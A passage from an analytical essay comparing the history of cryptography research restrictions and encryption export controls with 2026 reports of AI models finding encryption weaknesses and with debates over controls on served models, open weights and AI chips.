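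The American Council on Education, an association of universities, then brought the NSA together with representatives of the mathematical and computing societies. In February 1981 their study group recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send the NSA their cryptography papers before publication. The agency could ask for changes, and the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

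The NSA does not appear to have published a full list of submissions. Approximate figures in accounts from the 1980s suggest that it received 200 papers over the first several years and requested changes or withdrawal in fewer than ten cases. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's urging, not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the former students whose papers Hellman had presented. But an outside reviewer passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on Usenet, and Merkle published the ciphers at a conference the next year.

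Open research does not seem to have slowed. The Crypto conference first met in Santa Barbara six months after the study group reported, and it has met every year since. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published their influential definition of secure encryption in 1982. Some researchers may have avoided sensitive topics without telling anyone, but the field grew too fast to have lost much to a voluntary review.

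### The findings of late 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and had been promptly reported to the US government. They did not name any algorithm, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

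The government had already alluded to the findings on 2 December, when the NSA urged the owners of the most sensitive federal networks to replace old encryption immediately. On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office called the threat neither immediate nor widespread (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Prices of Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which depend on encryption, plunged while investors tried to interpret the warnings (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

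The *New York Times* reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop this research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Three days later, an Axios report by VandeHei (2026), *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, traced the talks back to the summer. He reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they had not broken encryption but could plausibly do so with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

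Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report, adds that Google had joined the pause. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had stopped at the NSA's request, Google in November and Anthropic, according to one source, in October. They also said the NSA was considering three rules: security clearances for sensitive work, a first look at important findings, and limits on what paying customers could ask models to do to encryption.

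On 8 December the NSA answered that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports" and was helping the companies resist foreign spies, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The quoted answer leaves open whether the agency had asked for a pause in one narrow field.

| Question | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did AI models find weaknesses in encryption now in use? | Yes. Both companies and the US and British governments confirm it |
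| Which encryption? | Nobody who knows has named it publicly |
| Can anyone exploit the weaknesses now? | Officials and the companies see no immediate threat, but outsiders cannot check |
| Did the NSA ask for a pause? | Anonymous sources told three news organisations that it did, and the NSA has not directly confirmed or denied it |
| Did every company stop? | Reuters' sources say all three did, while VandeHei was unsure |
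| Will the proposed rules bind anyone? | Reuters could not establish this, or which agency would enforce them |

### Replacing the old encryption

The remedy already existed because cryptographers had been preparing for a different threat, quantum computers. These machines use quantum physics to do certain calculations much faster, and a large enough one could break RSA and the newer elliptic-curve methods that protect most internet connections. No machine that large exists yet. In 2024 NIST published its first post-quantum standards, which are based on mathematical problems that cryptographers expect to be hard even for a quantum computer. Anthropic and OpenAI report that these standards do not share the weaknesses their models found.

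The algorithms for two jobs need replacing. The more urgent job is agreeing on a secret key. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted traffic to read later. Switching now does not protect a message that someone recorded last year. The second job is signing, which proves that a website or a software update is genuine. A forger needs a working attack at the moment of the forgery, so signatures are safe until somebody has one. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, reported in October 2025 that most of the human traffic it handled already used post-quantum key agreement, but signatures were much further behind.

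Operators also need to remove old methods when they add new ones. The FREAK and Logjam attacks succeeded in 2015 because servers that supported strong ciphers still accepted export-grade ones. The NSA's guidance told operators to find and remove old methods, including some that websites commonly use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their switch to new encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. Other organisations will take longer, and many will not know where they still use the old encryption. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Prince had been briefed on the findings, so his advice is probably a good guide, but he did not say that either method had failed.

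### HAWK and the lattice papers

Two findings published earlier in 2026 show what defenders gain from disclosure. One was in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that was competing to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. On 28 July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found a weakness that effectively halved the scheme's key strength. Finding it took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Halving the length of a 128-bit key divides the work of a full search by 18 billion billion. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

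The announcement put no users at risk, because nobody had deployed HAWK, and it spared future users a weak standard. If the company had kept quiet, governments might have spent years building the scheme into passports and software updates.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind the main post-quantum standards. One gives a theoretical attack that needs a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), an article in Fortune, says the attack would need computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten deployed systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, agreed that the attack does not break the US standards, but expected it to improve and advised organisations to keep switching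 to them. On 3 December NIST said it was still confident in the standards. It chose them and has a reputation to protect, but anyone can check its judgement against the papers and their computer-verified proofs.

The public had expert assessments of the lattice result within days. People had only official reassurance and rumour about the secret findings, even though these concern encryption they use now. But both published cases were easy ones. If a weakness in widely used encryption would let criminals read bank traffic before banks could change their encryption, there is no good argument for publishing a working method.

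### Withholding an attack and withholding a shield

The export rules withheld a defense, strong encryption. A foreign shop with a 40-bit browser was less safe from the first day, and would have remained so even if attackers had learned nothing new. Withholding an attack, by contrast, does not weaken anyone's existing protection. Defenders lose only if someone else finds the same weakness, or steals the details, before they have fixed it. Keeping an attack secret can therefore help defenders, provided that they are told enough to protect themselves and the secret lasts until they have done so.

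Such secrets have lasted for very different lengths of time. By 1974 the IBM team that designed the Data Encryption Standard knew a powerful general method for attacking ciphers. They built the standard to resist it and, after talks with the NSA, kept the method secret. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in about 1990. For about sixteen years, the American standard protected its users against an attack that most other cipher designers did not know about, and several foreign ciphers were broken with it once it was public. By contrast, the MIT team found RSA only four years after a British government mathematician found its equivalent in 1973.

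Theft can end a secret sooner. The NSA reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows to itself for more than five years. After losing control of its hacking tools, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. An anonymous group published the tools in April, and in May criminals used the flaw to spread the WannaCry program, which locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Many owners had not installed the fix, and replacing RSA throughout an organisation is much harder than installing a Windows update.

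Three companies do most of the comparable American work in 2026, so a single request can stop nearly all of it, which would have been impossible among the university mathematicians of 1981. The request was also private, and it came from a government that had forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Davida could refuse review and lose nothing, but a company that depends on official goodwill may find it hard to say no.

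### The arguments over a pause

The best argument for a pause is that defenders would learn little they need to know from further attacks on old encryption. They must already move off RSA and elliptic curves, and finding a second weakness would not change that. But it would give thieves another attack to steal from companies that, as VandeHei notes, police their own security. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this work.

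Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she sees no reason to assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She has an interest in the field's growth because she co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, which fits poorly with Altman's remarks. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) also calls it unwise to tell the laboratories to stop and predicts that it will not work.

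Her case is strongest for the new standards. The world is moving to lattice-based encryption, and a serious flaw would do the least damage if researchers found it before that move is complete. A pause on all cryptography research would stop the search for such flaws along with the attacks on RSA. The reported request may have been narrower, since Anthropic published its lattice papers more than a month after the date one of Reuters' sources gave for the start of its pause. But the company might have finished that work before the pause.

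The length of a pause matters too. One source told Reuters that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On that estimate, a Chinese laboratory could make similar findings by early March 2027, before Anthropic and OpenAI are due to finish replacing their own encryption. AISI's hacking tests imply a longer lead of four to seven months, which would end well before the two companies finish or at about the same time. Either way, most organisations would still be exposed, so a pause helps only if the switch to new encryption speeds up.

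A rule requiring clearances would add a burden that the 1981 system avoided. Reuters notes that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. The companies employ many foreign researchers, and one source said that some cryptographers might lose access to their own results.

Giving the NSA a first look, as proposed, raises a different problem. A researcher who finds a software flaw usually tells the maker, whose only interest is in fixing it. The NSA protects American government networks but also breaks other people's encryption, so it could gain by keeping some weaknesses open. In December it pushed for repairs in public, faster than the companies had expected. A duty to tell NIST and CISA at the same time would make a future NSA director less free to keep weaknesses open.

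## Which features of the encryption case carry over to AI

Governments have tried to restrict three things: models that companies serve over the internet, published weights, and chips. Each resembles encryption in some ways and differs in others, so a lesson from the encryption rules of the 1990s may hold for weights but not for chips. These differences matter because critics of limits on AI often cite those rules as proof that governments cannot control software.

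### Nine features compared

| Feature | 1990s encryption | Served models | Open-weight models | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protects, attacks or both | Protects its user | Both | Both | Neither directly, but they run models that do both |
| Cost of copying | Almost nothing | High, because the weights stay with the provider | Almost nothing, though the largest need costly hardware to run | Billions of dollars for a factory |
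| Number of suppliers | Hundreds | A few companies, mostly American | A few companies, mostly Chinese | One dominant designer and one dominant manufacturer |
| Foreign availability and its delay | Strong free software by September 1992 | Open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind in hacking tests | Immediate, for anyone who can run them | Chinese chips 3 to 4 years behind, plus smuggled and rented ones |
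| Does the rule weaken the product or withhold it? | Mostly weakens it | The June 2026 order withheld Fable 5 and led to a stricter filter | China's draft could withhold new weights | Both, through slower export chips and refused licences |
| Can someone remove a weakness centrally? | No | Yes, the provider can | No | No |
| Can the supplier revoke access? | No | Yes, within hours | No | Not after a sale, but a data centre can end a rental |
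| Legal protection as speech | Yes for source code, in the leading appeals ruling | No known ruling | No known ruling | Unlikely |
| Does the controlling state gain as an eavesdropper? | Yes | Not by withholding the model | No | No |

Whether a control hurts defenders or attackers more depends largely on four of these features: what the item does for its user, how soon a foreign substitute becomes available, whether the supplier can cut off access, and whether anyone can repair a weakened product for everyone at once. The cost of copying and the number of suppliers matter mainly because they affect how soon a substitute becomes available.

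The wish to eavesdrop explains much of why the government restricted encryption in the 1990s, but little of what it has done about AI models. A state at the centre of a network can watch what others send (the panopticon effect) or cut them off (the chokepoint effect), terms that Woodward and Rogoyski borrow from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. Allowing only weak encryption to be exported kept foreign messages readable, whereas the June 2026 order on Fable 5 cut foreigners off. Withholding a model that runs on its developer's servers can even deprive a government of information. Anthropic could detect the Chinese group's hacking campaign in September 2025 because the group was using its service, and it could not have watched the same group run a downloaded model. Eavesdropping is more relevant to AI that finds weaknesses in encryption, which could help the NSA read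 other people's messages.

Courts have not settled whether model weights count as speech. According to FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy*, Daniel Bernstein wanted to post his cipher's code so that colleagues could comment on it. That helped his case, because cryptographers read source code to learn each other's ideas. Nobody reads trillions of weights that way, so a government could argue that publishing them is more like handing over a machine. A publisher could reply that some safety research requires access to weights, as AISI acknowledges.

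### A shield and a tool for both sides

Encryption only protects data, so the export rules directly weakened protection for everyone who would have used a stronger product. AI models help attackers as well as defenders, so this part of the encryption case does not carry over.

Attackers and defenders both begin by finding a flaw. An attacker then needs one working exploit and one unrepaired machine, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it everywhere. Restricting a model that finds flaws slows both sides, and the result depends on which side would have used the model faster. Sometimes defenders are fast enough. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how, in July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the SQLite database program that only attackers knew about, in time for it to be patched before they used it. In Project Glasswing, finding flaws was quick and repairing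 them was slow, so the June order did little harm to defenders in eighteen days.

Access also helps some defenders much more than others. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research on organisations with old systems and small budgets, which face better-equipped attackers but cannot use AI themselves. A small hospital of this kind gains little from direct access to a powerful model, but it benefits when its software suppliers use one and it installs their fixes. A control that exempts software makers therefore hurts the hospital less than its own lack of access suggests.

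### How soon a substitute arrives

Once they had PGP, its users never had to catch up again, but with AI the wait for a substitute restarts each time a better closed model comes out. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, defines a substitute by the task someone needs it for, since a model may be good enough to find flaws but not to carry out an intrusion alone. Substitution also depended on the task in the 2026 tests, where weaker models could replace Fable 5 on the work in Amazon's report, but Kimi K3 could not replace the best American models at writing complete exploits.

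Restriction also delays some attackers more than others. Commey points out that a state or a rich criminal group can steal weights, train a copy on a served model's answers or buy access through a middleman, while a small defender often cannot. Restriction then delays the defender more than the attacker. Writing for CEPA, James Lewis calls the June order irrelevant because at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to America's, and China has announced programs that find flaws as Mythos does. He cites no tests of those programs, and his argument covers only states. An ordinary thief has few other ways to get such a tool, so he would gain nearly the tool's full benefit from a public release.

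Substitutes for chips arrive much more slowly, but better training methods reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall to an eighth in two years. Chips at the licence threshold of the November 2026 rule now need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but two years from now they could match the result in about six months. Chip controls can therefore hold back the newest models but cannot keep an older ability scarce for long.

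### Taking access back

Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours, whereas nobody could recall PGP. The security company Corgea likens the June order to the encryption rules in its blog post *The crypto wars are back this time over AI models*, but admits that a served model has "a real chokepoint" that encryption lacked.

A government can leave a hosted model in use while it gathers evidence because it can revoke access later, but it has to decide about open weights before anyone publishes them. It can also correct a mistake about a hosted model, as Washington did when it lifted the June order after eighteen days.

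Each time Washington uses its power to switch off AI models, it gives customers a reason to leave. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, compares this power to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, he expects that some countries may choose weaker models that Washington cannot switch off. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, was soon advertising a model "without the risk of export controls", according to *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026).

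Defenders can protect themselves by keeping a downloaded model ready, as Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. This is expensive. Moonshot, for example, suggests running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI chips. Most hospitals and small firms would have to rent the chips, and the chip supplier could then cut them off.

### Repairing a weakened product

Export ciphers still endangered websites fifteen years after the US government lifted most of the limits, because each server's owner had to remove them separately. Only Anthropic runs the filter on Fable 5, so it can loosen the filter for every customer at once, without leaving old versions running on neglected servers. Anthropic may still choose to keep the filter as it is.

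Open-weight models are more like encryption in this respect. When a company leaves attack material out of a model's training, security teams that want the missing ability have to retrain the model themselves, much as foreign Netscape users had to install McKay's free program. A hidden weakness, like the one in TEA1, could last even longer, because nobody can reliably check a model's weights for behaviour that its maker concealed.

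A slow export chip, like a weak export cipher, can't be improved after it is sold. But a slow chip only makes work take longer, whereas a weak cipher exposes its owner to thieves.

### A worked head start

Suppose a company builds a model that finds hidden flaws much better than any earlier one. Attackers get an equally good model after *L* months. Defenders get access after *D* months and then need *P* months to repair the flaws. Attackers can exploit the remaining flaws from month *L* until month *D* + *P*, so the danger lasts *D* + *P* − *L* months, or zero if that number is negative.

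The table gives the months of danger under different policies. The head starts of four and seven months come from AISI's comparison of open-weight and closed models. The repair times are assumptions.

| Policy | 3 months to repair | 6 months to repair | 12 months to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public release on the first day | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Defenders have access at once, attackers after 7 months | 0 | 0 | 5 |
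| Defenders have access at once, attackers after 4 months | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Defenders and attackers both wait, then get access together | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Defenders get access 3 months after attackers | 6 | 9 | 15 |

A control that gives defenders access first can remove the danger entirely if they finish their work before attackers catch up. If both sides wait, the danger starts later but lasts just as long, so waiting helps only if defenders use the time for other work, such as replacing default passwords. The control does harm when attackers find a substitute first, for example if a foreign intelligence service steals the weights while software makers wait for a licence. The June order briefly moved Mythos 5 from giving defenders access first towards making both sides wait, although Glasswing partners apparently kept the older Mythos Preview.

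A head start also helps defenders who cannot finish their repairs before it ends. If defenders repair 1,000 flaws at a steady pace over 12 months and attackers have the model from the start, each flaw stays open to attack for six months on average, or 6,000 flaw-months in total. With a four-month head start, defenders repair 333 flaws before attackers get the model, and the other 667 stay open to attack for four months on average, or about 2,670 flaw-months in total. A head start of a third of the repair time therefore removes more than half the danger. In general, the share of the danger that remains is (1 − *L*/*P*)², where *L* is the length of the head start and *P* is the repair time.

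A head start helps less when repairs are very slow. At their pace between May and November 2026, open-source maintainers would need about 45 months to patch the flaws already reported to them, so a seven-month head start would remove only about 29% of the danger. They could remove more of it by repairing the worst flaws first.

Real delays also vary. Commey treats the time defenders need and the time attackers need as random and independent. Suppose selected defenders have the model for *T* years before its public release. The chance that they finish before both the attackers' substitute and the release is:

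*m*/(*m* + *a*) × (1 − *e*^(−(*m* + *a*)*T*))

Here *m* is 1 divided by the defenders' average time in years, and *a* is 1 divided by the attackers'. If defenders take six months on average and attackers seven, a one-year head start succeeds only about 53% of the time, although it would look completely safe using the fixed numbers in the table. In one of Commey's examples, where defenders take two years on average and attackers three months, the chance is about 11%.

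Commey also compared four release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing the weights with safeguards worked best in 43.6% of them, and giving selected defenders the model before publishing it worked best in 31.3%. Keeping the model under control worked best in 18.3%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These figures depend on the range of assumptions, so they are not probabilities. Keeping the model under control worked best in 7.7% of cases with a narrower range and in 32.3% with a wider one. Choosing between the policies for a real model would require measurements that nobody has yet published.

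### How others have used the comparison

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer calls the encryption rules "a cautionary tale". He says they very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but motivated users got it anyway. He warns against relying on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, and against rules that set national security against economic interests.

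The warning fits open-weight models well, but served models less well, because their weights stay with the company unless somebody steals them. Vermeer also credits the early success of encryption policy to the NSA's agreement with universities around 1980. This seems generous, because reviewers rarely asked for changes and so were unlikely to cause conflict. For AI that needs large resources and physical goods that officials can monitor, he looks to nuclear controls instead. The comparison suits chips, although he expects such controls to stop working if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

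Gomes argues that model weights resemble encryption more than they resemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so governments should control the hardware. He is right that weights and encryption are both easy to copy, though the largest models spread more slowly because of the hardware they need. He proposes chips with security processors that could prove, for example, that a company had stayed below a limit on training. Officials could also issue temporary licences, and a chip would slow down or stop when its licence expired.

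The proposal to put a remote off-switch in chips has more in common with the Clipper chip than with the export rules, because buyers would again have to trust hardware that somebody else can control. Gomes cites a warning that even allies might avoid such chips, and he would require several parties to approve the switch's use. Hardly anyone bought Clipper, even though it also divided control between two agencies.

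Woodward and Rogoyski write that the encryption controls failed because knowledge spread through publications and open-source software while industry pressed for change. That is true for people who sought strong encryption, but it leaves out those who used whatever their browser offered. Their reply to critics who call model controls futile is stronger. They argue that even a restriction that eventually fails "fails slowly", and that a country without the best models suffers in the meantime. By the same reasoning, a leaky control can still delay its intended targets.

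A dispute in July 2026 concerned limits on foreign technology entering the United States, whereas the encryption rules limited exports. After reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models, a group representing 179 founders and companies objected, as did a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia. The coalition argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Microsoft and Nvidia profit when customers run open-weight models, but their argument is sound because American hospitals and security firms would obey such a rule, while attackers could keep the copies they already have.

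The June order drew the most direct comparisons to the encryption controls. In *Because We Can*, Weeraman (2026) argues that those controls bound only American sellers and their overseas customers, and likens the order to the old rule that treated showing cryptographic code to a foreigner as an export. The comparison fits Anthropic's foreign engineers well, but it fits customers less well because they never saw the model's code or weights.

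In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who ran the Commerce Department's export office in the Clinton years, lists encryption among several technologies for which strict American controls encouraged buyers to look elsewhere. Brokat's European banking customers did so, although most foreign buyers of ordinary software stayed with American products. Reinsch also warns that selling freely would put American technology in Chinese and Russian hands, and concludes that the best answer is to innovate faster. That advice does not help an official decide whether to release a particular model.

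Critics of chip controls rely on more recent history. Graylin and Rosenwasser call the controls "a cautionary tale, not a template" because Chinese models came closer to American ones while the restrictions grew. They do not estimate how close Chinese models would have come with more chips. They also treat Z.ai's release of GLM-5.2 the day after the June order as a response to it. The order may have influenced how Z.ai advertised the model, but large models take much longer than a day to train. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes the narrower claim that chip controls alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI. That is probably true, but controls can still delay China.

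In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, Dave Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity, criticises a January 2020 rule on software that finds objects in aerial images. He says controls make the most sense when others cannot easily recreate the technology and do not already have access to it elsewhere. Strong encryption had failed this test by September 1992, and model weights fail it once somebody publishes them. The best models available only as a service pass for some months, and advanced chips pass for years. Aitel also recommends numerical limits, which tell companies exactly what they may sell. The 40-bit limit on exported encryption was that clear, but it left foreign users with weak security.

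Supporters of controls prefer the Cold War as a precedent. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom's limits on technology sales to the Soviet bloc worked "for all intents and purposes". Those limits are a closer precedent for chip controls than encryption controls are, because they restricted machines that were hard to copy. However, central planning makes their effect on Soviet computing hard to measure.
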